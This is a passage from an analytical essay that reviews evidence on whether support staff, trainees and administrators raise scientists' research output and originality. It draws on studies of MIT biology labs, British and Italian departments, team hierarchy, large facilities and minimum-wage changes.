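The gains from support also look smaller once we subtract the time scientists spend managing it. Suppose a scientist has 20 hours a week for research, and output follows the multiplicative formula with the earlier exponents of 0.6 for the scientist's time and 0.2 for support. If assistants needed no supervision, a second one would raise output by 15%. If each assistant takes two hours of the scientist's week, the second raises output by only 7%, the third adds almost nothing, and the fourth reduces output by 3%. If each takes one hour, output rises until there are five assistants.

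Larger groups also have more pairs of people who need to talk to each other. Six people form 15 pairs, and twelve form 66. Kenna and Berche (2011) built a mathematical model of research groups in which quality rises in proportion to the number of researchers up to a certain group size, and then no longer rises significantly.

Cook and colleagues found no sign of such a limit in the number of papers. A curve did not fit their data significantly better than a straight line, so each member seemed to add about as much in larger groups as in smaller ones. But most of the groups had fewer than ten people, and the largest had 31, so this is weak evidence about very large teams.

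The need for supervision is also a weak reason to choose trainees over support staff, since a new doctoral student needs more of it than a technician with ten years' experience. Alberts and colleagues suggest that staff scientists could run the laboratory day to day and train its new members. A staff scientist who did this well would save the lead scientist more time than supervising them took.

### Does university administration slow research down?

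Critics have a different worry about operations staff. They complain of "administrative bloat" at universities and fear that administrators create forms and meetings for everyone else. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, described an analysis from the years after the 2008 recession. It showed that the number of non-academic administrative and professional employees at American colleges had more than doubled in 25 years, far outpacing growth in students and faculty.

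Jenkins and Wolf (2022) found that the number of managers and non-academic professionals at 117 British universities grew by about 60%, from just under 32,000 in 2005/06 to almost 51,000 in 2017/18. Professional staff as a whole grew by only 16%, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Student experience’ roles speed expansion of professional ranks*, so universities were changing the kind of staff they employed more than the number.

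Jenkins and Wolf also visited six universities to find out why. Much of the growth was a response to competition for students and went into welfare, careers advice and marketing. University leaders scrutinised academic posts carefully but seldom challenged the case for senior professional posts. This supports the suspicion that nobody checked whether the new posts were worth the money. But careers advisers aren't research support staff, and the number of technicians per academic in British physics and bioscience departments fell over part of the same period.

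Elsewhere it is hard to tell whether non-academic staff numbers have grown much. Higher Ed Strategy's *Check-in on Administrative Bloat, 2025 Edition* (2025) combines Canadian statistics in two ways, which imply that the number of non-academic staff grew by 85% or by 170% in twenty years. The consultancy doubts both figures, because universities' spending on non-academic salaries rose at about the same rate as their spending on academic salaries over 25 years.

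Growth would matter for research only if the new staff slowed scientists down. Licitra's *New Report Offers Roadmap for Reducing Regulatory Burdens on Research* cites a later Federal Demonstration Partnership survey of more than 11,000 researchers, which again found that administration took up over 40% of federally funded research time. The Partnership blames the combined requirements of many agencies and offices. Hiring fewer administrators would not remove the agencies' rules and might leave scientists with more of the paperwork.

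Studies of whole universities give mixed results. *Do non-academic professionals enhance universities’ performance?* (Baltaru, 2018) followed 100 British universities and found that those that increased their professional staff relative to students had slightly higher rates of degree completion, but no better or worse research quality in either 2011 or 2017. HSE University's *Administrative Staff Are Crucial to University Efficiency* describes a study of 252 Russian universities, which found that non-academic staff were linked to higher efficiency in teaching universities but not in research universities. In Australia, *The Influence of Administrative Intensity on Efficiency* (Tran, Dollery and Yarram, 2023) found that efficiency rose with the share of administration up to a point and then fell.

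*How do professional staff influence academic knowledge development?*, a review by de Jong and del Junco, contrasts an Italian study, in which researchers who spent more time on administrative procedures produced less, with a British one, in which universities with relatively large administrations did better at research. The findings may be compatible, because the Italian study measured scientists' own paperwork and the British one measured the number of people employed to do it. We would expect both results if administrators take paperwork off scientists' hands.

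None of these comparisons can rule out selection, and they count grant officers and marketing teams in the same category. They give little support to the claim that administrators generally hold research back, and not much more to the claim that hiring them helps.

### Four questions that divide the views

If support is an ordinary input, adding staff should raise output, but by less each time. If supervising and coordinating staff takes too much time, output should eventually fall. If judgement is scarce, laboratories with more staff should publish more papers but few additional important ones. The multiplier view implies that output should rise a lot, and most for the best scientists.

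If support is an ordinary input, a scientist who loses a helper should recover quickly. A long decline in output would suggest that the helper had knowledge or did work that colleagues couldn't easily replace. This is why economists have studied what happens after helpful scientists die.

**Does dividing the work reduce originality?** A scientist who hands over the experiments has more time to think, but may miss the odd result that would have prompted a new idea. Advocates of support expect the extra time to matter more than the missed results. Someone who thinks judgement comes from doing the work would expect teams of leaders and helpers to produce many competent papers but fewer surprising ones.

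**Does output grow once support becomes cheap?** If a shortage of help is holding scientists back, they should produce much more research when help becomes much cheaper. If they are short of good ideas, output should level off once they have tested the ones they have. And if scientists still have to check the work, their time will limit output even if the help is free.

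## Laboratories compared: does output rise with support staff?

In comparisons of laboratories in several countries, those with more people usually publish more papers. But most people in these laboratories are doctoral students and postdocs. Few studies count technicians separately, and their results are mixed on whether technicians raise output.

### Thirty-five years of MIT biology

The most detailed records come from the biology department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which for decades published an annual report listing everyone in each laboratory and their job. Conti and Liu (2015), in *Bringing the lab back in*, used these reports to follow 119 lead scientists and 5,694 members of their laboratories from 1966 to 2000. They related the number of people in each job to how many papers a laboratory published in a year and to its chance of publishing in *Science*,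 *Nature* or *Cell*, three of the most prestigious journals in biology.

The average laboratory had about five postdocs, three doctoral students and two technicians. According to Howie's *Who to Hire?*, an article for the laboratory supplier Fisher Scientific, one more person in a laboratory of that size was associated with an extra quarter of a paper a year. Since the laboratories published about five papers a year each, 10% more people was associated with about 5% more papers. An extra postdoc was associated with 0.31 more papers a year and an extra doctoral student with 0.14. Extra technicians made no detectable difference.

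The result was different for the top journals, which published about 15% of the department's papers. One additional lab member was associated with an 8% higher chance of publishing in them. Technicians helped about as much as doctoral students or postdocs with their own fellowships, while postdocs without fellowships made no detectable difference. The result for technicians is the opposite of what the scarce-judgement view predicts.

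Perhaps technicians raise a laboratory's total number of papers as well as its chances in the top journals, but the increase in the total is too small to detect. Even if the 8% means eight percentage points, and each success is an additional paper, a technician would add only 0.08 papers a year. That is about a quarter of what a postdoc adds, and it would be easy to miss among laboratories whose totals differ by several papers.

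Technicians may also help to make papers bigger. Suppose a laboratory has enough results for two modest papers. A technician then breeds a strain of mice that lets the scientists test the idea behind both, and they publish one strong paper in *Cell* instead. The laboratory's paper count is now one lower, and the technician has to help finish another paper to restore it. Liu suggests that doctoral students do well in the top journals because they can more easily work on long, risky projects. The same could be true of technicians, who don't need a first-author paper to get their next job.

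The study can't rule out another explanation, that scientists who aim for *Cell* are also the ones who hire technicians. It also covers a single, exceptional department. In *The (Changing) Knowledge Production Function*, Conti and Liu (2013) count six Nobel laureates and 43 members of the National Academy of Sciences among its scientists, and warn that their findings may not apply beyond elite North American laboratories. The 2013 paper leaves out the years before 1970 because the department defined its staff categories differently then, but the 2015 study includes them.

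Conti and Liu found that each new member added less than the last until a laboratory reached 25 people, after which adding more was counterproductive, according to Pipette Gazette's *How Big Is Your Lab?* (2015). Howie puts the turning point for publications in top journals at 22 people.

These limits are less certain than the average effects. Researchers often look for a turning point by fitting a parabola, which must fall after its peak even if output in real laboratories only levels off. The average laboratory in the department had ten members, so probably few had more than 25, and there would be little evidence of whether output falls or levels off beyond that size. If Conti and Liu did fit a parabola, the twentieth member would add about 0.08 papers a year, a third of what the tenth adds. A laboratory head would therefore have reason to stop hiring well before reaching 25.

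### Do other laboratories show the same pattern?

Cook and colleagues also used their British survey to estimate how much each kind of group member adds to output. Their figures cover five years, and the table shows the yearly averages.

| One more | MIT biology, extra papers a year | British biology, extra papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoc | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| Doctoral student | 0.14 | 0.31 |
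| Research assistant or associate | no figure | 0.40 |
| Technician | no detectable effect | no detectable effect |

The British numbers are more than twice as large, perhaps because British scientists got full credit for papers with many authors. In both countries, though, a postdoc adds a little over twice as much output as a doctoral student, and technicians add no detectable output.

The British result for technicians is weak evidence that they have no effect. Groups had only half a technician on average, so the number varied little between them. Cook and colleagues asked scientists to count shared staff as fractions, but respondents might easily have forgotten staff in a shared workshop. The survey also relied on volunteers, and Cook and colleagues could use replies from only about one in seven of the scientists they emailed.

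Research assistants did better. Each one was associated with about 57% as many extra papers as a postdoc, though the difference could be due to chance. On these figures, an assistant is better value if they cost less than 57% as much as a postdoc. However, assistants had no detectable effect on papers with the lead scientist as first or last author, the usual positions for whoever led the work. They may have contributed mostly to projects that other groups led.

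The British data also don't support the finding about top journals. Only the number of postdocs had a detectable link with citations per paper. This isn't quite the same test, because a technician could help a laboratory publish one outstanding paper without raising its average citations per paper much.

Cheng (1984) reached a more favourable conclusion about technicians in *Organizational staffing and productivity in basic and applied research*, a field study of research units. Adding technicians initially raised productivity more than adding scientists did. The more applied the research, the less technicians added to productivity and the more scientists added.

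The word "initially" may explain much of this. A technician who already knows the methods can start producing measurements within weeks, while a scientist may spend the first year planning a project. Suppose the technician adds 0.2 papers a year from the start, and the scientist adds none in the first year and 0.5 a year after that. The technician is ahead after one year, but after two the scientist is ahead, with 0.5 papers to the technician's 0.4. The type of research doesn't explain why Cheng and the MIT study disagree, because Cheng found technicians most useful in basic research, and MIT's biologists did a great deal of it.

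Other studies look only at the size of the group. Cook and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Carayol and Matt that found diminishing returns to size in laboratories at a university in Strasbourg. Baccini, Barabesi and colleagues (2013), in *Crossing the hurdle*, add that productivity in the Strasbourg laboratories rose and then fell with age. Since laboratories of different sizes may also differ in age, age could explain part of the apparent effect of size. A finding about total size also can't show whether a laboratory should next hire a technician or a postdoc.

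Studies of size also disagree. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 51 papers, of which 15 found that output grows faster than size and nine found that it grows more slowly. But nine of the 15 were about whole universities or institutes. Among the 12 papers on research teams whose findings weren't split by situation, three found that output grows faster than size, three that it grows more slowly and three that it grows in proportion. Two found that output rose and then fell, and one was unclear.

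### Technical and administrative staff in Siena

The best data on support staff come from the University of Siena in Italy. Baccini and colleagues studied 942 permanent researchers there, in fields from law to medicine, between 2008 and 2010. They calculated each department's ratio of technical and administrative staff to permanent researchers. The ratio averaged 0.51, about one staff member for every two researchers, and ranged from 0.08 to 1.41.

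The study measured output in three ways: the number of articles, books, chapters and conference papers that each researcher had entered in the university's own repository; the number of publications in Scopus, a large commercial database; and the h-index, which is 10 for someone with ten papers that have at least ten citations each.

Many researchers had no output on some of these measures, so Baccini and colleagues used a two-part model of whether a person had published anything and how much active researchers published. A rise of one in the staff ratio went with 74% lower odds of having nothing in the repository. Among active researchers, it went with 56% more publications there and a 45% higher h-index.

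Raising the ratio by one would mean hiring one more member of support staff for every permanent researcher, which would triple the support staff of an average department. One more for every ten researchers is associated with about 4.5% more publications and a 3.8% higher h-index. On this estimate, an average department with 10% more support staff would have about 2% more publications, close to the result of the multiplicative formula with the exponent of 0.2 used earlier.

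For Scopus publications, the estimated increase was only 17% for each rise of one in the ratio, and this could be due to chance. That is a serious weakness, because Scopus gives the cleanest count of recent research papers. Researchers enter their own work in the repository, and some of it has not been peer reviewed. The h-index covers a whole career, so the staff a department had in 2010 can't have contributed to most of the papers behind it. But Scopus covers law and the humanities poorly, which is why Baccini and colleagues used the repository as well.

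Differences between fields may account for some of the effect. Experimental science departments had the most staff per researcher, but Baccini and colleagues adjusted for just three broad areas, one of which includes both chemists and mathematicians. If chemists have more technicians and also publish more papers, the model will attribute a difference in publishing habits to the technicians. The model also treats all 942 researchers as independent, although everyone in a department shares one staff ratio. The results are therefore less certain than they appear, because there are far fewer independent comparisons than researchers.

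In the same study, active researchers who attended every faculty meeting had about half as many Scopus publications as those who attended none. This fits the argument that support helps by freeing scientists' time from administrative work, but researchers who have lost interest in publishing may have more time for meetings.

### Do elite scientists get more out of their groups?

None of these studies shows whether support helps better scientists more, but comparing prestigious universities with others might. If scientists at prestigious universities are more talented on average, and help multiplies talent, each group member there should add more papers than one elsewhere. If help only adds to a scientist's output, each should add about the same number in both places.

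Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*, using data on 78,802 faculty at 262 American universities between 2008 and 2017. They classed each person's papers as group papers if they were written with non-faculty colleagues at the same address, and as individual papers otherwise. Then they ranked the universities in each of 25 disciplines by prestige and divided them into ten bands.

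Faculty in the top prestige band published about twice as many papers as those in the bottom band, but their group members were hardly more productive. Each step up in prestige was associated with only 0.0075 more papers a year per member. Over a career, the number of group papers also rose with the number of group members in almost the same way in the more and less prestigious halves of departments.

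Elite faculty had more people working with them. In disciplines where faculty usually lead research groups, the top band had on average 4.2 times as many funded doctoral students and postdocs per faculty member as the bottom band, with ratios ranging from 1.4 in psychology to 8.2 in biology. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this advantage in labour largely explains why elite faculty publish more. At face value, this suggests that group members add to a scientist's output rather than multiply it.

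The finding about individual papers is less clear than that conclusion implies. With each step up in prestige, individual papers (those written without group members) rose by 0.04 a year and group papers by 0.06. Over the nine steps from bottom to top, the increases are 0.36 and 0.54 papers a year, so individual papers make up two-fifths of the total increase. Zhang and colleagues call this part modest and don't explain it. They mention that prestigious universities may employ more administrative staff and require less teaching, but they didn't measure administrative support.

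The similar output per member is also compatible with multiplication. In the multiplicative formula, the marginal product of help is b·Y/L. If every scientist hires until one more person would add too little output to justify the cost, and that threshold is the same for all of them, then b·Y/L is the same for everyone, and so is output per member, Y/L. With b at 0.2, a scientist who is twice as productive with the same help would hire 2.4 times as many people and publish 2.4 times as many papers. That scientist would gain more than others from any given increase in help, but would have the same number of papers per member.

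The similarity is even less surprising given how Zhang and colleagues count group members. They identify members from the author lists of papers, which leaves out anyone who never becomes an author. Conti and Liu report that about 35% of doctoral students and postdocs in the MIT records published nothing during their training. Technicians, too, are often not named as authors. Counting only people who publish will tend to make output per member look similar across groups.

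To get closer to cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues studied 778 faculty who changed universities in mid-career. They matched people in the same discipline with similar records, some of whom had moved to departments with more funded labour and some to departments with less. Three to four years later, those who had moved to departments with more funded labour had on average 0.9 more group members than the others. This is good evidence that the supply of funded trainees affects group size, but it doesn't directly show what happened to the movers' output of papers.

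Zhang and colleagues expect output to rise in proportion to labour, but the effect in their own figures appears smaller. If 4.2 times the labour goes with twice the papers, doubling the labour goes with about 40% more papers. This estimate is rough because the two figures don't cover exactly the same disciplines, but it is close to the 48% that Cook and colleagues found in Britain and to what the MIT figures imply.

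All three estimates mostly cover trainees. Zhang and colleagues' measure of funded labour includes only doctoral students and postdocs, who usually want to publish their own papers. A technician or a grants manager might help in different ways.

### How much depends on where a scientist works?

Scientists who move to another university keep their talent but lose their old workshops, grants office and colleagues. If local support matters a great deal, their output should change after the move. In *Where Discovery Happens*, Chandra and Xu (2025) tested this with life scientists in the United States, following 25,845 who had moved once. They measured output by counting papers in 15 journals, giving more weight to more-cited papers and more influential journals.

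For each move, the study measured the gap in scientists' average output between the old and new institutions, then estimated what share of that gap the mover's own output closed. The share would be zero if output depended only on talent and 100% if it depended only on the institution. The estimate was 50% to 60%, so a scientist who moves to a place where average output is twice as high can expect to produce about 40% to 50% more.

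Scientists whose output is already rising may get offers from better institutions, and the move could then wrongly get credit for the rise. Chandra and Xu found no sign of such a rise in the ten years before a move. Output changed about two years afterwards, as we would expect given how long research takes to publish. This timing is approximate because they inferred the dates of moves from publications.

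The institution's effect includes far more than support staff. Chandra and Xu attribute about two-thirds of that effect to stars, whom they define as the top 5% of scientists at each institution. If none of the star effect comes from support, everything else about an institution explains at most 17% to 20% of the differences between places. For the scientist who moves to a place with twice the average output, that is a gain of 12% to 15%. This gain would include the effects of equipment, money, teaching loads and colleagues who aren't stars, as well as local support staff.

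But this limit isn't firm. Chandra and Xu say that the star effect can include the stars' laboratories and students, so some of it may come from support. Their estimate has also changed a great deal since the previous year's draft, *Productivity Differences in Fundamental Life-Sciences Discovery* (2024), which put the institution's share at 40% to 50% and attributed only 20% to 25% of this to stars. On those figures, everything except stars could explain 30% to 40% of the differences between institutions, about twice the limit above.

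A study of scientists who change universities can also miss the effect of support staff entirely. If every university provides equally good technicians, they won't explain any difference between universities, even if research couldn't continue without them. And if a scientist brings a technician along, the method counts the technician's contribution as part of the scientist's talent.

The effect was smaller for people in leading roles. Chandra and Xu put the institution's share at about 60% when they counted all authors, but only about 40% when they counted just first and last authors. Lead scientists, who are usually last authors in biology, may therefore depend less on local conditions than the people who help them.

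These estimates can't be used to tell whether more productive scientists gain more from a good institution, because Chandra and Xu assume in their model that an institution changes everyone's output by the same percentage. Under that assumption, the most productive scientists automatically gain the most papers.

### What selection does to the figures

A later version of the study, *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery* (2025), finds that better scientists tend to work at better institutions. The correlation is 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. Comparisons between institutions therefore overstate how much the better ones raise output, because some of the difference comes from the scientists they attract.

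The same thing can happen between laboratories, and it can make a small effect look large. Take the multiplicative formula again, with the scientist's hours fixed. Suppose laboratories differ in size partly because better scientists can justify hiring more people, and partly through luck, such as a grant that happens to come through. Let k be the share of the variation in size (measured in logarithms) that comes from talent. A comparison between laboratories will then show an exponent of

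b + (1 − b)·k

when the true exponent is b. If size depends only on luck, k is zero and the comparison gives the right answer. If size depends only on talent, the comparison gives 1, whatever b really is.

Cook and colleagues found an exponent of 0.57 for group size. A true exponent of 0.2 would produce this figure if talent explained 46% of the variation in size. Doubling a group would then raise its output by 15%, rather than the 48% the comparison suggests. Nobody knows the real share, but 46% is plausible. The similar results from Britain, MIT and American universities in general don't remove this worry, since better scientists probably attract more people in all three.

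Selection should also inflate the apparent effect of technicians on output. In Cook and colleagues' data, laboratories with more postdocs tended to have more technicians, so technicians were probably working with the better-funded scientists. This makes it more striking that technicians had no detectable effect on the number of papers, either in Britain or at MIT.

Technicians may add few papers, but these comparisons can also understate their contribution because they hold the number of postdocs and students fixed. If a technician's work helps a laboratory win a grant, and the grant pays for a postdoc, the postdoc gets the credit for the papers that follow. A student the technician has trained gets credit in the same way. Scientists may also hire technicians mainly for slow work, such as maintaining a colony of animals for years. Their laboratories would then publish fewer papers than others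 of the same size, even if the technicians increased their output.

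## Does dividing leaders from helpers cost originality?

Support staff could raise a laboratory's output but make its work less original if scientists who hand over the experiments miss the unusual results that matter. A laboratory head interviewed for Shibayama, Baba and Walsh's *Adaptating Organization in Science* (2013) said that heads who no longer do experiments quite often misread results and give silly instructions. Junior members tend to follow these instructions blindly, especially if the head is famous.

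At MIT, laboratories with more technicians were more likely to publish in top journals. But those journals also publish thorough answers to familiar questions, so researchers have compared more direct measures of originality with how teams divide the work.

### Counting the people who lead

Many journals make authors state what each of them did. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected these self-reports for 89,575 papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *PNAS* and *PLOS ONE*. They grouped the 25 most common activities by which ones the same people tended to do. They used the term lead authors for people who did the activities in one group, which were "conceive", "design", "lead", "supervise", "coordinate", "interpret" and "write". They counted the other activities, such as "perform", "collect", "analyze" and "comment", as support.

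The L-ratio is the number of lead authors divided by the total number of authors. Suppose a professor designed a study, a postdoc wrote it up, and a technician, a statistician and two students collected and analysed the data. Two of the paper's six authors are leads, so its L-ratio is 2/6, or 0.33. If the technician and the statistician had also helped to interpret the results, it would be 4/6, or 0.67, with the same people doing the same experiments. A team with a low ratio is called "tall" and one with a high ratio is called "flat".

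Xu and colleagues measured originality in two ways. A paper is novel if it combines topics that rarely appear together. It is disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it was built on. The usual disruption index is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

where i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both, and k is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. If these are 30, 10 and 60, D is 0.2. A score of 1 means that everyone who used the paper ignored its predecessors, and −1 means that everyone cited them together.

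Flat teams were more likely to write novel papers, while tall teams more often developed existing ideas. Papers from tall teams got more citations in the first ten years, but papers from flat teams got more after twenty. Lead authors published more papers a year in tall teams, and supporting authors published more in flat ones. The pattern held when Xu and colleagues compared the same person in different teams and adjusted for team size, grants and members' ages. Lead scientists therefore seem to face a trade-off, because having more people who only help goes with more papers and quicker citations but fewer new ideas.

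Some of this evidence is indirect. Papers with contribution statements are too recent to have twenty years of citations, so Xu and colleagues trained a model to estimate who had led each of 16.4 million older papers. Its estimates of the L-ratio had a correlation of 0.66 with the reported values, so they captured less than half of the variation. The model relied partly on how long people had been publishing and how often others had cited them. It could therefore classify a team with one eminent scientist and five beginners as tall even if the beginners had come up with the idea.

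The L-ratio also leaves out anyone who isn't an author. If two scientists run a study with four technicians who aren't listed as authors, the team's L-ratio is 1, the maximum. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how authors share the work than of how much support a team has.

### A second count gives the opposite answer

In *Do more heads imply better performance?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted only the authors who had "conceived and designed the experiments". Across 141,550 papers from the PLOS journals, those with a larger share of such authors tended to be less disruptive. Zhao and colleagues then matched teams of the same size, field and year whose planners had similar experience. Papers conceived by more than 80% of their authors ranked about five percentile points lower on disruption than papers conceived by at most 20%. Five-year citations peaked when about 70% of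 the authors helped conceive the work.

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) note in *Not Just Large* that these findings conflict, and suggest that the definitions explain why. The L-ratio also counts people who supervise, coordinate, interpret and write. Perhaps work is more original when more people help interpret the results, and less original when a committee settles on a question that nobody objects to.

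The two sets of figures are also hard to reconcile because Xu and colleagues count conceiving a study as one of seven ways to lead, so their share of leaders should be at least as high as Zhao and colleagues' share of conceivers. But Xu and colleagues report an average of 43% for *PLOS ONE*, and Zhao and colleagues report 54% across the PLOS journals. Liu and colleagues, who say they use Xu and colleagues' definition, find that half of the papers in PLOS journals and *PNAS* from outside East Asia score above 75%. The three groups must have processed very similar statements differently, and it isn't clear which group got it right.

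The link that Zhao and colleagues found is also small. Adding the share of conceivers to their model raised the variation in disruption that it explained from 4.6% to 4.8%, so who designs a study may matter for originality but explains little of the difference between papers.

### Who plans, who does the experiments and who writes

In 2010 Shibayama and colleagues surveyed 396 heads of biology laboratories at Japanese universities instead of relying on author lists. They analysed the 309 laboratories that had at least one junior researcher and one doctoral student. The heads said whether people of each rank had no role, a supporting role or a leading role in six tasks. The planning phase covered choosing a subject, forming a hypothesis and planning experiments. The execution phase covered doing the experiments and analysing the data, and the last task was writing.

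Only about 35% of laboratories followed the textbook arrangement, in which the head plans and the members do the experiments. Members had a leading role in planning in 32% of laboratories, and heads had a leading role in doing experiments in 49%. Members had a leading role in writing in 53%.

Shibayama and colleagues then related these patterns to papers and citations per researcher over five years, adjusting for the head's early record, the university's rank, the budget and other factors. They compared laboratories that did only basic research, which aims to advance theory, with those that did at least some applied research. The table converts their estimates into percentages for one step up the scale, such as from a supporting role to a leading one.

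| One step more of | Basic: papers | Basic: citations | Applied: papers | Applied: citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' part in planning | +32% | +52% | no clear change | +43% (weak evidence) |
| Head's part in execution | +23% | +59% | −24% | −32% |
| Head writing instead of members | +31% (weak evidence) | +59% (weak evidence) | no clear change | no clear change |

In basic research, the laboratories that shared planning and bench work did better on both papers and citations. In applied research, heads who did experiments gained less from it. Shibayama and colleagues attribute the difference to how predictable the work is. A basic project changes direction as results come in, which is easier if the same people plan and run it, or at least work side by side. An applied project more often has a fixed goal, so the members can follow the original plan.

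Papers and citations measure output and influence, but they don't measure originality directly. The study also provides little evidence about technicians, because Shibayama and colleagues assumed that technicians usually only execute tasks and left them out of the questions about tasks. The "members" who helped to plan were junior faculty, postdocs and students. Experience seemed to matter, since most of the gain came from involving junior researchers. In basic laboratories, adding doctoral students brought no further benefit and may have reduced the gain. In lower-ranked universities, the link between members' planning and citations was too weak to distinguish from chance.

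That last result could mean that only able members plan well. It could also mean that heads share planning when they have able members, who would have raised output anyway.

A much larger study also suggests that leaders who stay closely involved in the research produce more original papers. In *The golden cage of science*, Zhang, Bi and Zhou (2026) compared the citation records of the first author, who usually does the research, and the last author, who usually directs it, across 5.3 million papers. Papers with a wider gap between the two records got more citations but were less disruptive. When someone in the top 5% worked with someone in the bottom 30%, the paper ranked about four percentage points better on disruption and about two points worse on citations if the more-cited author was first instead of last.

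But high disruption isn't always a sign of an important idea. In the same data, papers by pairs of authors who both had weak records were the most disruptive on average, and half of those papers had nine citations or fewer.

### Staff scientists at large facilities

The closest evidence on support staff comes from facilities that are too expensive for one university, such as synchrotrons, which produce intense X-rays. Visiting scientists compete for time at these facilities, and the facility's own scientists help with the experiments. In *Co-leading Teams Drive Scientific Novelty in Large-scale Research Infrastructures*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 273,109 papers from 76 such facilities. They counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals, and used a model like Xu and colleagues' to guess which authors had led.

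After adjustment for other differences, 35.8% of papers by visitors alone were novel, compared with 35.9% when in-house scientists were authors in a supporting role and 37.9% when they shared the lead. The gain of about two percentage points is modest, and it appeared only when in-house scientists helped to direct the work.

Staff in a supporting role did help some visitors. Among teams whose leaders had never published with the facility's staff before, supporting staff were associated with a 22% higher chance of a novel paper and co-leading staff with an 18% higher chance. Among teams with earlier ties, only co-leading staff were associated with a higher chance, of 4%. Newcomers may need someone to explain what the machine can do, while experienced visitors already know this and may gain more from a colleague who questions the experiment. Results also varied by field, and in the life and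 health sciences, teams with supporting staff were at least as likely to produce novel papers as teams with co-leading staff.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also found that novelty was highest when in-house scientists made up about 46% of the team. Novelty peaked when in-house scientists held about 32% of the leading roles. When they held more than 64%, it was lower than in teams where they only played supporting roles. The researchers suggest that a team dominated by in-house scientists falls back on the facility's routines.

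The 64% figure is less solid than it sounds. The researchers fitted a parabola,

change in novelty = 0.254x − 0.397x²

where x is the in-house share of leadership and the change is on the scale that their statistical model uses. A parabola that starts at zero and peaks at 0.32 has to return to zero at 0.64, whatever the papers beyond that point are like. When Zhang, Li and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between facilities, the coefficients became 0.467 and −0.448. The peak then moves to about 52%, and the curve never falls below its starting level. With a continuous score for novelty instead of a yes-or-no measure, the hump disappeared. The advantage of sharing the lead survived the adjustment for facilities, so it is the safer finding.

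Many in-house scientists help visiting teams without becoming authors, and the study counts those teams as visitors working alone. The true difference between teams with and without support could therefore be larger than the study found.

### Does the project choose the team?

None of these studies assigned people to teams, and the type of project may determine how the work is divided. LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves, needed many specialists whose tasks fitted together. *North-south scientific collaborations on research datasets* describes LIGO's scientists as working in clusters of smaller teams, each answering to leaders in its tier. LIGO's discovery was not routine, but most projects that need this much organisation probably start from a question someone has already worked out in detail, while a vague hunch is easier to pursue with one colleague.

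Comparing the same scientist in different teams doesn't solve this problem. If a scientist spends the spring exploring a hunch with a friend and the autumn running a large survey with ten assistants, the spring paper will probably have the flatter team and be more novel. But swapping the two teams might not change how novel either paper is. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility at the facilities, where an exciting proposal may attract in-house scientists who want to help lead it.

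A better comparison would use differences in hierarchy unrelated to the project. Liu and colleagues found differences between countries that may be of this kind. Fewer than half of a paper's authors lead in 45% of papers from China, 40% from South Korea and 36% from Japan, compared with 21% elsewhere, and larger teams explain only a small part of the gap. Tall teams are more common in countries where people more readily accept unequal power. But these countries also differ in funding, language and many other things that could affect originality, and Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the taller teams were less original.

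Hierarchy itself plausibly reduces originality, but this has not been proven. There is even less reason to think that hiring a technician makes a laboratory less original, because the studies are mostly about how existing team members share decisions.

### Keeping the output without the cost

Xu and colleagues point out that a laboratory can change who takes part in decisions without hiring or dismissing anyone. The change can also take little time. If five support staff join the scientist's existing one-hour weekly meeting, the laboratory loses 2.5% of their working time. With the exponent of 0.2 used earlier for support, output falls by about 0.5%. If a technician mentions one odd result and the scientist sees that it matters, the gain could easily exceed that loss.

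Experienced staff are the obvious first choice to help plan individual experiments and interpret the results, while one or two people still choose the question. This division would respect Zhao and colleagues' warning about too many designers, but nobody has tested it. The Japanese results give some reason for the head to keep most of the writing when the work is basic research, because fitting a surprising result into existing theory takes wide knowledge.

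Bringing the scientist back to the bench risks losing more output. With an exponent of 0.6 for scientists' time, spending four hours of a 20-hour research week there would reduce output by about an eighth if those hours achieved nothing. In exploratory work they may well achieve a lot, because the scientist can spot a failing experiment weeks earlier and learn what a new technique can really measure. In applied work with a settled plan, the Japanese figures suggest that the head should leave the experiments to others.

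## What happens when scientists lose support

Sudden losses of support can serve as natural experiments, which avoid the selection problem in comparisons between laboratories. Nobody seems to have studied the ideal case, in which some laboratories lose technicians at random, so the evidence comes from events that partly resemble it: rises in the cost of student assistants, deaths of helpful colleagues, mass dismissals at government agencies, and grants that arrived late. Laboratories coped fairly well when someone else on the team could give the help they had lost, but had more trouble when nobody else was able or allowed to do the work.

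### When student assistants cost more

Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff (2024), in *The Effect of Minimum Wage Changes on University Research Labs*, used state minimum wage increases to study what scientists do when junior help becomes more expensive. American states raise their minimum wages for reasons unrelated to any particular laboratory. Using the grant accounts of 11,182 laboratories at American research universities between 2000 and 2019, they compared laboratories in states with large increases to those in states where the minimum wage changed little or not at all at the time. Undergraduate research assistants often earn close to the minimum wage, while universities and funders set postdocs' pay separately, so an increase mainly affects the cost of the most junior help.

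After a typical large rise of 8.3%, laboratories employed 7.1% fewer undergraduates and paid for about 10% fewer days of their work. Much of the fall came from laboratories that stopped employing undergraduates. Postdocs' time stayed about the same, but graduate students worked about 7% more days. The average laboratory had been paying for 86 undergraduate days and 174 graduate student days a quarter, so it lost about nine undergraduate days and gained about twelve graduate student days.

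We would expect this if junior help is an ordinary input. The graduate students also had little work to take over. At one university in the data, undergraduates worked about four hours a day, so nine days a quarter is less than three hours a week.

The number of papers barely changed. Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff conclude that the effect on scientific production is probably minor, which is fair for a wage rise of this size. The result does not show that assistants add nothing, because the average laboratory had 1.18 undergraduate assistants and lost only 7.1% of that help, or 0.08 of a person.

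Suppose each undergraduate adds 0.31 papers a year, as a doctoral student did in the British survey of biology groups. This is probably generous. Losing 0.08 of an undergraduate would then reduce a laboratory's output by about 0.026 papers a year. The average laboratory published about four papers a year in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, so this would be a fall of about 0.6%. Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff's estimates for a wage rise of 8.3% are consistent with anything from a 6% fall in PubMed papers to a 6% rise, a margin of error about ten times as large as the 0.6% fall.

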